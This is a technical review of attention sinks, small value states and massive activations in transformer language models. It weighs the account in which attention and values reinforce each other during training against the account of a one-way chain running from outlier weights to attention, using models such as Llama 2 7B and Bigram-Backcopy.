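# Outlier circuits and mutual reinforcement between attention scores and value states in pre-trained transformers

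## Attention sinks, small value states and massive activations

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and combine information across the tokens by a weighted averaging called attention. Most trained transformers share three traits. A few tokens, usually just the first one in the text, receive most of the attention weight in many parts of the network, regardless of their meaning (attention sink). The vectors these tokens contribute to the average are unusually small (value-state drain). In the middle layers, the same tokens also carry a few numbers that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical (massive activation).

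Attention sinks, small value states and massive activations make it harder to compress models, run them on very long texts and tell from attention weights what a model uses. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of sinks and lists recent models, including Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS, whose designers altered the attention mechanism to weaken or absorb sinks. Researchers agree less on where the three traits come from. On one account, high attention and small value states strengthen each other during training. Other researchers trace the extremes to a chain of outlier weights and activations, or to gradients and the optimizer, which turn prediction errors into weight changes.

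### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first turns every token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. From then on each token has a running vector of its own, the residual stream, and the layers change it only by adding to it. (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out this view of the architecture in detail.) One fixed coordinate of the stream is a channel. Every layer has two blocks: an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token by itself. In current models each block normalizes the stream before using it. For the Llama family, Meta's widely used open models, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write one step as

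h′ = h + F(norm(h)), with norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Here h is a token's vector before the block, h′ is the same vector after it, ‖h‖ is the length (norm) of h, d is the number of channels, and F is the block's computation, which for attention also uses other tokens' vectors. Since blocks only add, a huge number that a block adds to the stream stays there until a later block adds its negative. Normalization divides a token's vector by its length, so the next block receives only the vector's direction, and its input would be the same if the vector were a thousand times longer.

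The attention block contains many heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies each token's normalized vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of token i's query with token j's key and divides by a constant, which gives a score sᵢⱼ, also called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

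The weights are positive and sum to one for each token i. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is the value of token j. Another learned matrix, the output projection, maps this sum back to the full width of the stream.

Models that generate text also have a causal mask, which sets sᵢⱼ to minus infinity whenever j comes after i. This makes the corresponding attention weight zero, so a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every later token can therefore attend to the first token, but the first token can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly one, and no later token can change its vectors in any layer.

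The feed-forward block expands a token's normalized vector to several times its width, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original width. In Llama models, the middle step multiplies two projections of the same input, which allows very large outputs for inputs that point in particular directions.

### Three extremes in one short prompt

Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, show attention sinks, small value states and massive activations occurring together in Llama 3.1 8B when the model is given a start-of-text token followed by "Summer is warm. Winter is cold."

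In layer 24 the marker took a large part of the weight across multiple heads. That makes it an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of a head's attention from most later tokens, whatever its content. Other tokens behave the same way if they come first. The required share is a matter of convention. Su and colleagues give one criterion that counts a token as a sink if the attention it collects from all positions exceeds the average over tokens by a large factor, for instance 1,000. But each position's weights sum to one, so that average is always exactly one, and a token in a text of L tokens can collect at most L. With a factor of 1,000, a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer cannot contain a sink, and the marker in front of "Summer" would not qualify. Counts of sinks from different papers are therefore hard to compare without their thresholds.

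Guo, Pai and colleagues also compared the norms of the value states across all layers and heads, leaving out 2% of outlying values to keep the plot legible. A value state is the vector that a token contributes to a head's output before it is multiplied by the attention weight. They measure it after the output projection, because that is what reaches the residual stream, while some other papers measure it before. The marker's value states were much smaller on average than those of the other tokens, a pattern called a value-state drain. Guo, Pai and colleagues credit the observation to Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), who studied the chat version of Llama 2 7B in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*. In most of the model's heads from layer 3 to layer 31, two sink tokens near the start of the text had value norms close to zero. In some heads in the last layer,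 however, the second of these tokens received less attention than other tokens and had a much larger value norm.

The third extreme is in the residual stream. From layer 1 to layer 30, counting from zero in a 32-layer model, the marker's vector was much longer than those of the other tokens. Where researchers have examined individual coordinates, they have found that very few coordinates account for such lengths. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a coordinate whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. Of the roughly 40,000 numbers in the hidden state for a short prompt, at most four met the definition, all in channels 1415 and 2533. A vector with 4,096 coordinates of size 0.2 has a length of about 13, so one coordinate of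 2,622 would account for nearly all of the vector's length.

Massive activations like these make compression hard. Storing that hidden state as 8-bit integers with a single scale covering −2,622 to 2,622 makes each step about 20. Values with magnitude below about 10 then round to zero, which leaves only about 100 of the 40,000 values nonzero.

Massive activations are easy to confuse with "outlier features", an older term for channels whose activations are moderately large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which was a channel with massive activations.

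The token with the longest vector in the stream can have the smallest values because normalization gives the value matrix a vector of standard length for every token, and the matrix can map the sink's particular direction to almost nothing. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang et al., 2025) reports the same combination of a long vector and small values in Llama 3 8B, where the first token's keys were also small. That token still received high scores because the angle between its key and the other tokens' queries was small enough to make up for the short key. The paper also reports sinks in small models and on random sequences of tokens, so the effect is not peculiar to the Summer prompt.

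The tokens that take this role differ between models. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in Llama 2 13B. In Llama 2 7B they also appeared at the first period or line break, and in Mixtral 8x7B at words such as "and" and "of" as well.

### Why softmax makes a no-op awkward

Attention heads specialize in particular tasks. For example, one head in BERT, an early transformer from Google, links direct objects to their verbs, so it has nothing useful to add for a token that is not a noun. Its best output for such a token is close to zero, which researchers call a no-op. Guo, Pai and colleagues call a head dormant on such inputs and active on inputs where its output matters.

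Softmax cannot set every attention weight to zero. The weights are positive and sum to one, so the output is always a weighted average of value vectors. This average is small only if the vectors cancel or if most of the weight lies on a vector that is itself small. Cancellation can happen (an even average of 100 mutually orthogonal unit vectors has length 0.1), but it depends on the text. A token that is always present and always has a small value vector is a more reliable way to produce a small output.

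Say a head puts 0.95 of its weight on a token whose value has norm 0.1, and spreads the other 0.05 over tokens whose values have norm 1 or less. The norm of the output is then at most

0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145

With all the weight on the ordinary tokens, it could be as high as 1.

A sink receives nearly all of the attention only if its score is far above the others, and no finite gap gives it a weight of exactly one. If n other tokens share the same score, the sink's score must exceed theirs by ln(19n) to reach a weight of 0.95, which is about 5.2 for 10 other tokens and 9.9 for 1,000.

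Deleting the sink would change the output even though the sink itself contributes little, because softmax would rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. In the example, each of them would grow twentyfold, and the bound on the output would rise from 0.145 back to 1. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe ran into this problem when discarding tokens to save memory. They scored each token by its attention times the norm of its value. This rule ranked sink tokens so low that it could have discarded them, so they manually exempted the first few tokens.

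### From separator tokens to massive activations

Attention sinks were first seen in BERT, which has no causal mask. Its input contains separator tokens that mark where a passage ends. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators, whereas an even spread would have given the two separators in each input a combined share of about 1/64. They proposed the no-op reading, with some support from their finding that, from layer 5 on, small changes in the attention to separators hardly changed BERT's loss. Another possible reason was that separators gather information about the whole passage for other heads to use, but this fitted badly with the fact that heads processing a separator put more than 90% of their weight on the separators themselves. BERT's sinks show that a causal mask isn't necessary for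 sinks to form, though it can help to explain why sinks in later models sit at the start of the text.

An attention head can perform a no-op by attending to a separator only if the separator contributes little to the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* by measuring the norm of each token's vector after the value matrix and the output projection. The rank correlation between attention weight and this norm was −0.69 for separators and −0.06 for ordinary tokens, so separators that received more weight tended to have smaller vectors. This is the oldest evidence that high attention goes with small values, but because it is a correlation in a trained model, it doesn't show whether the high attention or the small values came first.

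Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, brought in the extreme activations. In a fine-tuned BERT, more than 97% of the outliers they recorded (values over six standard deviations from the mean) were at separators, periods and commas. The head that corresponded to the worst channel put almost all its weight on such tokens, and their values were small. In vision transformers, uninformative background patches played the same part. Their hypothesis has four steps:

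1. To leave a token's vector unchanged, a head puts nearly all its weight on uninformative tokens that can have small values.
2. Softmax then needs a wide gap between scores.
3. Normalization shrinks whatever enters the attention block, so the feed-forward block before it has to produce a very large output for the gap to survive.
4. Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the gradient always favors a still wider gap, and the outliers keep growing as training goes on.

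This theory already concerns training, but it only describes how the no-op creates pressure toward outliers. It treats small values as something the model can learn and doesn't explain how they and the attention might drive each other.

The name "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023). They wanted models to run on endless text while storing only the keys and values of recent tokens. With the last 1,024 tokens in memory, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 5,158 on a long book. With the first four tokens and the last 1,020, its perplexity was 5.40. Replacing the first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, which suggests that their position matters far more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues explained that attention weights must sum to one, so the model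 has to put weight somewhere even when no token is relevant, and almost every later token can attend to the initial ones.

In February 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues coined the term "massive activations" and linked them to attention sinks. In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear abruptly in the output of the second layer, and from the third layer on, attention concentrates on the tokens that have them. When they tested the same prompt, "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the sinks were "Summer" and the first period, so tokens other than the first can also become sinks.

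### Feedback in training, circuits in the finished model

High attention and small value states cannot reinforce each other while a trained transformer processes a prompt, because the prompt passes through each block only once, in order. Within a head, the attention weights and the values come from the same normalized input through separate matrices, so neither can influence the other in that layer. A value can affect attention only in later layers, through what the head adds to the residual stream. Generating text runs the network again for each new token, but the causal mask keeps the first token's vectors the same every time.

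Mutual reinforcement has to be a claim about training. Training changes the weights in many small steps, and each change can depend on how strong the sink has become and how small its value state is by then. Guo, Pai and colleagues claim that, over the course of training, attention on a sink token further suppresses its value state, and a small value state draws more attention to the token.

An outlier circuit is the set of linked weights, channels and heads in a trained model that produces a massive activation and turns it into an attention sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace part of one through the 64 blocks of Llama 2 7B. Block 4, a feed-forward block, adds the extreme values to the residual stream, the blocks after it leave them almost unchanged, and block 62 cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating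 Channel in Large Language Models*, locate the start of the circuit more precisely. In the models they study, a single channel in the input to one feed-forward block controls whether a token develops massive activations, and the position of that channel is fixed for each model.

A researcher can test a circuit by changing a number inside a finished model and running it again. Testing for feedback requires a record of how attention and values changed during training, or new training runs. The Llama 3.1 measurements show the three extremes together, but they cannot establish whether feedback occurred during training. Meta provides no intermediate checkpoints for Llama, and Guo, Pai and colleagues used another model, OLMo, to follow the extremes through training. The circuit and feedback claims are compatible, since a one-way chain in the finished model may have resulted from a two-way process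 during training, though it may also have formed without feedback.

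## The case that attention and value states reinforce each other in training

To find out how attention and value states might strengthen each other, Guo and colleagues trained a transformer small enough to describe with a few equations. It has one layer and one attention head, and its training data make the head useful at only a few tokens. The model develops both an attention sink and a value-state drain. In a simplified version, two variables, a score and a value, describe the sink, and Guo and colleagues proved how each changes during training while the other stays fixed.

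### A head that is useful only at some tokens

The training data come from the Bigram-Backcopy task. Every sequence opens with a start token, followed by characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the task draws the next one from a fixed table of probabilities, based only on the current character. Guo and colleagues estimated this table from pairs of neighboring characters in Shakespeare. The three most frequent characters ("t", "e" and the space) are triggers, and the character after a trigger is a copy of the one before the trigger. If the text runs "h", "e", the next character must be "h", and the one after that comes from the table's row for "h".

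A feed-forward block can learn the table, because looking up an entry requires only the current character. Copying requires information from an earlier position, which only the attention head can supply. Guo and colleagues confirmed that the trained model splits the tasks this way by switching off each part. Without the feed-forward block, predictions after ordinary characters were almost as bad as random guesses, but copying stayed well above chance. Without the head, copying was worse than chance, and predictions after ordinary characters were as good as before.

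At a trigger, the head put most of its attention on the preceding character. At ordinary characters, it mostly attended to the start token, which had the smallest value state in the sequence. The head was therefore active at triggers and dormant elsewhere, though in some inputs triggers also acted as sinks.

Copying also limits which values can shrink. The value of "h" has to push the prediction toward "h", or the head could not produce the second "h" after "h", "e". That push makes the prediction worse when the head attends to "h" from an ordinary character, where the table already gives the right answer. The model never has to predict the start token, so that token's value can shrink. Guo and colleagues expect sinks and drains in any head if the model predicts well without it on some inputs but needs the values of most tokens to stay large for others.

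Both kinds of prediction were nearly as good as they could be after about 1,000 steps, but the start token's attention score, measured as its lead over the other tokens' average, kept rising. This is the first sign that something more than learning the task is going on. The score grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, then sped up, and leveled off only around step 100,000. The norm of the start token's value fell the whole time. Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers* and also saw attention rise while the value norm collapsed toward zero.

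### Two variables for one sink

Guo and colleagues start their theoretical analysis at the point where the model has nearly learned the task. They assume the feed-forward block already outputs the correct log-probabilities after an ordinary character. They set the attention score of every ordinary token to zero and let each character's value raise only the log-probability of that character. The start token's score and value remain free.

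Suppose that n characters follow the start token and the last of them is an ordinary one. The model's output for a possible next character k is then

outputₖ = log pₖ + (e^α βₖ + mₖξₖ) / (e^α + n)

Here pₖ is the correct probability of k, α is the score of the start token, and βₖ is the part of its value that affects character k. The number mₖ counts how often k has appeared so far, and ξₖ is the size of k's own value. A softmax turns these outputs into predicted probabilities. (Strictly, each ordinary character has its own α, but they all behave alike.)

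The fraction is the head's entire contribution. Since the feed-forward block is already right here, the head should ideally add nothing. Each ordinary token has a score of zero and counts as e⁰ = 1 in the attention softmax, so with n ordinary tokens and a start-token score of α, the start token's share of the attention is e^α / (e^α + n). With n = 100, that share is 0.01 at α = 0, about 0.60 at α = 5 and about 0.97 at α = 8.

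The rest of the attention goes to ordinary characters. If k has appeared 10 times and its value has size 5, then with β at zero the head adds 50 / (e^α + 100) to the log-probability of k. At α = 0 this is 0.50, which raises the odds of k by about 64% relative to a character that adds nothing. It is still 0.20 at α = 5, and falls to 0.016 at α = 8.

In this model, a value can be large and still harmless, because the final softmax ignores any amount that the head adds equally to all characters. If every βₖ were 10, for example, the start token's value would have a norm of 80 but do no harm.

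### Attention grows while the value stays fixed

Guo and colleagues sum up the dynamics of the simplified model in a theorem with three parts. The theorem assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with vanishingly small steps. In part (a), β is the same for every character and does not change, and only α is trained. They prove that α then grows without limit:

α(t) = ½ log t + r(t)

where t is training time and r(t) stays within fixed bounds.

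The factor of ½ comes from how quickly the loss shrinks as α grows. Once e^α is much larger than n, the leak shrinks in proportion to e^(−α). A small error in the log-probabilities raises the loss in proportion to the square of the error, so the remaining loss and its gradient on α shrink as e^(−2α). The equation dα/dt = C e^(−2α), with C a constant, has the solution α = ½ log t plus a constant. Since softmax weights never reach zero, a little loss always remains and α keeps growing. This requires some characters to leak more than others, because an equal leak from all characters would not change the output of the final softmax and so would put no gradient on α.

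This growth is extremely slow. The time needed to reach a given α increases as e^(2α), so reaching α = 8 takes about e⁶, or 400, times as long as reaching α = 5. That figure assumes the sink already dominates. With 100 ordinary tokens, it overstates the slowdown, because at α = 5 the sink's weight is only 148, against a combined 100 for the other tokens. In the full equation, as long as the leak is small, the growth rate of α falls by a factor of roughly 100 between α = 5 and α = 8.

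The result only loosely fits the logarithmic stretch in the trained model, because that model used Adam, an optimizer that rescales every step, whereas the theorem is about plain gradient descent. The theorem also makes a more specific prediction: all ordinary characters end up with nearly the same score on the sink, since each α follows the same ½ log t. Guo and colleagues also found such a concentration of scores in the large model OLMo.

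The paper describes part (a) as small value states reinforcing attention, but the proof supports a slightly weaker claim. When β is the same for every character, it drops out of the equation for α, so α grows exactly as fast with β at 10 as with β at 0. Attention can grow in this model because the sink's value is neutral, and the size of that value does not matter.

### The value flattens while attention stays fixed

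Part (b) swaps the roles: α is fixed and β is trained. Guo and colleagues prove that β settles at

βₖ → (average of the initial β) + e^(−α) (average of mξ) − e^(−α) mₖξₖ

The last term cancels the leak. If k receives an unwanted push from its own appearances in the text, the sink's value pushes k down by the same amount. The other two terms are the same for all characters, so they don't affect the prediction. When α is high, there is little leak to cancel, and β approaches a constant vector.

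For a random start, this makes the value much smaller, because positive and negative entries mostly average out and training keeps only the average. With V characters, the norm falls by a factor of about √V, or 8 for the task's 64 characters. Here high attention does lead to a small value. At a low α, the cancelling term is large, and β has to be large too.

However, part (b) does not predict a value of zero. An eightfold drop leaves a remainder, which plain gradient descent does not remove because it has no effect on the final softmax. When Guo and colleagues trained the simplified model together with its feed-forward part in a simulation, the start token's value remained a sizeable constant bias. It went to zero only when they passed β through an additional trainable matrix. This matrix is a reasonable addition, since a real transformer also computes its values with matrices, but the theorem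 doesn't cover it. The collapse toward zero in the trained model is therefore stronger than the theorem proves.

### The gradients behind the loop

The simplified model depends on a particular task, but half of the argument holds for any attention head. Bu and colleagues write down the gradient of the loss L on the value of token j:

∂L/∂vⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ uᵢ

where aᵢⱼ is the attention from token i to token j, and uᵢ is the upstream gradient, the gradient of the loss on the head's output at token i. It follows in one step from the fact that the output is a weighted sum of values. Each position sends its error signal to each value in proportion to the attention it pays.

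A sink's value receives error signals from all the later tokens that attend to it. If 100 later tokens each give the sink 0.95 of their attention and all have the same upstream gradient u, its value receives a gradient of 95u. A token that gets 0.0005 from each of them receives 0.05u. If the error signals point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and the sink receives closer to 10 times a typical signal than 95 times. Measurements also show gradients accumulating at the sink. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) tracks gradients in a 1-billion-parameter model and finds the excess at the first token mainly in the keys and, above all, the values. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that the amplified value gradient and the sink develop together during training.

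Bu and colleagues describe a feedback loop that begins when a head with no useful update to make puts high attention on a sink token. This amplifies the gradient on the sink's value state, and the optimizer shrinks that value to keep it from disturbing the output. The head can then attend to the sink with even less effect on the output.

In the formula, attention only scales the gradient on a value, and the error signals determine its direction. If the head's output is useful, high attention makes the value grow. The value shrinks only where a smaller output lowers the loss, so the argument has to assume from the start that the head is learning a no-op.

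For the way back, from values to attention, the relevant gradient is the one on the scores. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive it as

∂L/∂sᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ (bᵢⱼ − Σₗ aᵢₗ bᵢₗ), with bᵢⱼ = uᵢ · vⱼ

The number bᵢⱼ measures how far the value of token j points in the direction that raises the loss at token i. Gradient descent raises the scores of tokens whose b is below the weighted average and lowers the scores of those above it. Attention moves to the values that most reduce the loss, and those values then change to reduce it further. Agarwal and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop. In their account, it produces specialized values that carry information, nearly the opposite of a drain.

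A head reduced to single numbers shows how the same loop can shrink a value. Let the correct output be zero. The sink has value v and receives a share a of the attention, and all other tokens have value 1, so that the output is z = av + (1 − a). With the loss ½z², gradient descent changes the sink's value and its score s at these speeds:

dv/dt = −a z

ds/dt = a (1 − a)(1 − v) z

As long as z is positive, more attention makes the value fall faster. A lower value in turn makes the score rise faster, through the factor 1 − v, so the two reinforce each other. If v were above 1, the score would fall and the token would lose attention. The size of the value matters here because no final softmax cancels a constant output.

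### What happens when both can change

Parts (a) and (b) each freeze one half of the loop. Part (c) lets α and β train together, and it weakens the case considerably. Guo and colleagues prove that every combination of the form

βₖ = c − e^(−α) mₖξₖ

is a global minimum of the loss, for any α and any constant c. Put into the output formula, the cancelling term removes the leak completely and leaves only a constant. This works for a sink with 97% of the attention and equally well for a start token with 1%. The theorem therefore allows training to end without a sink. Guo and colleagues say so themselves, and add that in practice the trained models settle where α is fairly large.

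The single-number head can end in the same way. If it starts with 100 other tokens, equal scores and v = 0, and the two equations run together, the sink's share of the attention rises from 0.01 to about 0.32 and its value falls to about −2.1. At that point the sink exactly cancels the other tokens, so the output is zero and training stops. The feedback operates throughout but stops before it produces either extreme. Most of the attention is still on the other tokens, and the sink's "drained" value is about twice as large in magnitude as theirs.

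Cancellation works this well only because the context never changes. The theorem assumes that each character has the same count mₖ at every position, and the single-number head always has the same 100 neighbors. In real sequences the counts vary, but the same fixed vector β is used for all of them. The table continues the earlier example, with a value of size 5 and n = 100. It assumes that β cancels the leak perfectly when k has appeared 10 times, and that k has appeared 15 times in another sequence.

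| Sink score α | Sink's share of attention | βₖ needed to cancel 10 appearances (c = 0) | Error in log-probability with 15 appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | −50 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.34 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.97 | −0.017 | 0.008 |

No choice of β removes the last column for all sequences at once, but a larger α shrinks it. Varying counts should therefore favor a large α, which needs only a small correction from β, so both extremes return. As in part (a), the leftover error falls as e^(−α), so α should again grow as half the logarithm of time.

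This is an inference from the output formula, and Guo and colleagues do not prove it. If it is right, it also implies that, within the loop, attention pulls the value down much more than the value pulls attention up. Late in training, the value would already have cancelled the average leak, and the variation between contexts, which does not depend on the size of the sink's value, would drive attention upward.

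A theorem about a similar task supports the main step. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) considers sequences of tokens with random content, where one token is a trigger. The model has to output zero at every position except the trigger, where it has to output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. Ran-Milo proves that if a single softmax attention layer does this with a small enough worst-case error, then with high probability it puts nearly all its attention on the start token at every position except the trigger.

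The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a noticeable share of attention goes to ordinary tokens at a position where the output should be zero. Their content is random, so the value matrix can keep the output near zero only by mapping many of them to nearly zero. But then two tokens with clearly different content have almost the same value, and the head cannot output the right average at the trigger. The Bigram-Backcopy task has the same conflict, because the values needed for copying do harm the rest of the time. The result is weaker for models with several layers, where it guarantees a sink only in some layer at some position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, Ran-Milo found a head with almost no attention on the start token, while others had strong sinks.

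Ran-Milo's theorem concerns which solutions exist, whatever the training method, so it doesn't depend on feedback between attention and value states. It also gives another reason for the start token's small value state. At the first position, the start token can attend only to itself, and the task requires an output of zero there too. Its value state must therefore be close to zero even if no later token attends to it.

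### When the head has something to output

*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) analyzes scores and values that train together. In its model, the head's output is trained with the logistic loss to point in a fixed, nonzero direction, and all tokens start with equal scores. The paper proves that attention ends up entirely on the token whose initial value points furthest in that direction. A token with a small initial lead gets more attention, which makes the updates to its value larger and increases its lead. If all positions share the same target and the same leading token, they all converge on that token, and the result looks like an attention sink.

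However, the sink's value keeps growing along the target direction instead of shrinking as it would in a value-state drain. It grows because a larger output always slightly reduces the logistic loss. The result confirms that training scores and values together can concentrate attention even when spreading it out would work just as well. It also confirms that the value-gradient argument has a limit, since high attention here enlarges the value it falls on.

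How far attention concentrates also depends on the loss. With a squared error, the model can hit its target exactly, so the gradient vanishes when attention has concentrated only partway. The single-number head stopped early for the same reason. Varre and colleagues find a similar partial effect when the model has to match a probability distribution, which is closer to the head's situation in the Bigram-Backcopy task.

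### Training without softmax

Guo and colleagues also tested their account by changing the attention function. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and uses positive scores as weights without making them sum to one. A head can then output nothing by giving every token a weight of zero. If the loop depends on softmax pushing unused attention onto the start token, ReLU attention should prevent it from forming.

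A one-layer model with ReLU attention learned both parts of the Bigram-Backcopy task within about 200 steps, but the start token's score did not rise and its value did not shrink. Ran-Milo reports the same result for attention on a different task, where ReLU models reached comparable accuracy with almost no weight on the start token, and gives an explicit ReLU solution that never attends to it. Varre and colleagues also saw no concentration of attention in their model with ReLU or sigmoid weights. They point to the comparison with the average in the softmax score gradient. Under softmax, one token can gain attention only if others lose it, and without that competition a small lead does not grow by reinforcing itself.

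Bu and colleagues object to ReLU as a remedy because replacing softmax alters the whole attention mechanism and might have side effects on what a model can learn. Such a broad change is also a weak test of whether attention and value states reinforce each other. ReLU removes the need for a sink, so there is no unusual attention to affect the value state. Both extremes would disappear whether each drove the other or attention alone drove the value state.

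Guo and colleagues suggest that the causal mask makes training favor the start token as the sink. When they trained the one-layer model without a start token, the first character of the sequence did not become the sink. Triggers and delimiters seemed to become the sinks instead. Being first was therefore not enough in this small model, and the tokens that replaced the start token may be those whose values were least necessary for the head's function.

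The one-layer model also leaves out the third extreme, massive activations. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on this task, these appeared only in deeper models that combined softmax attention with Adam. A more direct test for the other two extremes would keep softmax and hold the start token's value at an ordinary size throughout training. If small values draw attention, the sink should form more slowly or stay weaker. A large constant value in the Bigram-Backcopy model should leave the growth of attention unchanged if the value only has to be harmless.

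## The case for a one-way chain from outlier weights to attention

A second account centers on massive activations, which the one-layer model lacks. It holds that a few very large weights in an early layer produce a massive activation, which turns its token into an attention sink, with no causal effect in the other direction. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (2026) takes this view, calling massive activations the "upstream catalysts" of both sinks and value-state drains.

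### Three kinds of outlier in Llama 2 7B

The chain begins in a feed-forward block, which in Llama models has three weight matrices. The gate and up projections each turn a token's normalized vector into a longer list of numbers (11,008 in Llama 2 7B). The block applies the nonlinear function SiLU to the gate projection's numbers, then multiplies each result by the matching number from the up projection. The products are the block's neurons. The down projection maps the neurons back to the 4,096 channels, and its entry in row k and column i sets how strongly neuron i affects channel k.

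An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, define three types of outlier, each as a number more than 1,000 times an average:

- A weight outlier is a weight that exceeds the mean size of its row by that factor.
- An activation outlier exceeds the mean size of the activations around it. It can be a neuron or a channel of a layer's output, and in the second case it is a massive activation under another name.
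- An attention outlier is a token whose total attention exceeds the average over all tokens.

An and colleagues followed the outliers through the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. In the second layer, large gate and up weights produce values as much as a thousand times the average size in a few neurons, at the first token and at some tokens with little meaning, such as periods. Outlier weights in the down projection carry these values to channels 1415 and 2533, and the residual stream keeps them there through the middle layers. From the third layer on, the same tokens draw high attention scores and have comparatively small value states. The last two layers contain outlier weights again, and numbers of the opposite sign gradually cancel the massive activations. Attention outliers weaken at the same time, and some heads in the final layer have none.

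The three types of outlier also coincide closely. The neurons and channels that the outlier weights connect each overlapped 100% with those that had activation outliers. The tokens with outlier neurons also overlapped 100% with the tokens with massive activations. Of the tokens with massive activations, 95% were also attention outliers, averaged over heads and over 100 texts of 2,048 tokens.

The 95% figure is the share of massive-activation tokens that are sinks, so a sink without a massive activation would not lower it. The threshold behind the figure is also unclear. With a factor of 1,000, two tokens in a text of 2,048 can both qualify only if they together hold almost 98% of all attention. An and colleagues report an attention outlier in the short prompt "Summer is warm!", so they must have used a looser threshold in at least some cases.

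Overlap alone doesn't show which outliers cause which. The evidence for the direction is the order of the layers, since the second layer's feed-forward block runs before the third layer's attention. But An and colleagues describe attention outliers as present in all layers, and any in the first two layers must have another cause, because the massive activations don't exist yet.

### An amplifier for one direction

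The second layer applies the same weights to every token, yet only one or two tokens in a text come out with massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain this by the shape of the feed-forward computation. If x is the token's normalized vector, and gᵢ and uᵢ are the rows of the gate and up projections for neuron i, then

neuronᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · x) (uᵢ · x)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged (SiLU(5) is 4.97). Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked on 1,024 sentences that it does so for the tokens with massive activations in Llama 2 7B. For these tokens each neuron is therefore close to a product of two dot products with the same x. The down projection adds up such products, so the output in channel k is a quadratic function of x:

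outputₖ ≈ xᵀ Sₖ x

where Sₖ is a symmetric matrix computed from the block's weights. In most channels Sₖ has no dominant direction. In the channels with massive activations, a single eigenvalue λ is far larger than all the others, which means that Sₖ responds strongly to one direction s and hardly at all to the rest. With s as a vector of length one, the output reduces to

outputₖ ≈ λ (s · x)²

Normalization gives x a length of √d, so s · x equals √d · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the token's vector and s. The result is

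outputₖ ≈ λ · d · cos²θ

Sun, Canziani and colleagues print λ · √d · cos θ, which omits the square in their previous line, λ(s · x)². The expression should be λ(√d · cos θ)². Suppose that λ is 2.5 and d is 4,096. A token whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with s then gets an output of 2,560, and a token with a cosine of 0.02 gets 4.1, a ratio of 625. The printed formula would give 80 and 3.2, a ratio of only 25. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given vector, so tokens with no particular relation to s get ordinary outputs.

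The formula also gives a large output for a vector that points exactly away from s, but the block does not. The input to SiLU is negative for such a vector, and SiLU maps large negative numbers to nearly zero.

The amplifier is consistent with the weight outliers that An and colleagues describe. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large entries in the down projection for the high-gain channels, and the gate and up rows of the same neurons pointed along almost the same line. If both rows are multiples of s, the neuron's contribution to λ is the product of their two coefficients and the down weight. Because these three large factors are multiplied together and then by the squared length of x, no single weight has to be as extreme as the activation it helps to produce.

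All the affected channels share nearly the same s, so they spike together. The ratio between their activations is also fixed, because cos²θ is the same for every channel of a token and only λ differs. The four massive activations that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in Llama 2 7B fit this well. They form two pairs with nearly equal ratios, 2,622 to 1,547 (1.69) and 802 to 477 (1.68). If the amplifier alone produced both pairs, the token with the smaller pair had a cosine with s about 55% as large as the other token's.

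Sun, Canziani and colleagues call a block that writes massive activations a step-up block, and one that cancels them a step-down block. The table gives the positions of both, where block 2n − 1 is the attention block of layer n and block 2n is its feed-forward block. The step-up entry for Llama 3 8B follows from *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), which traces that model's massive activation to the first layer's feed-forward block.

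| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64 | 2 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
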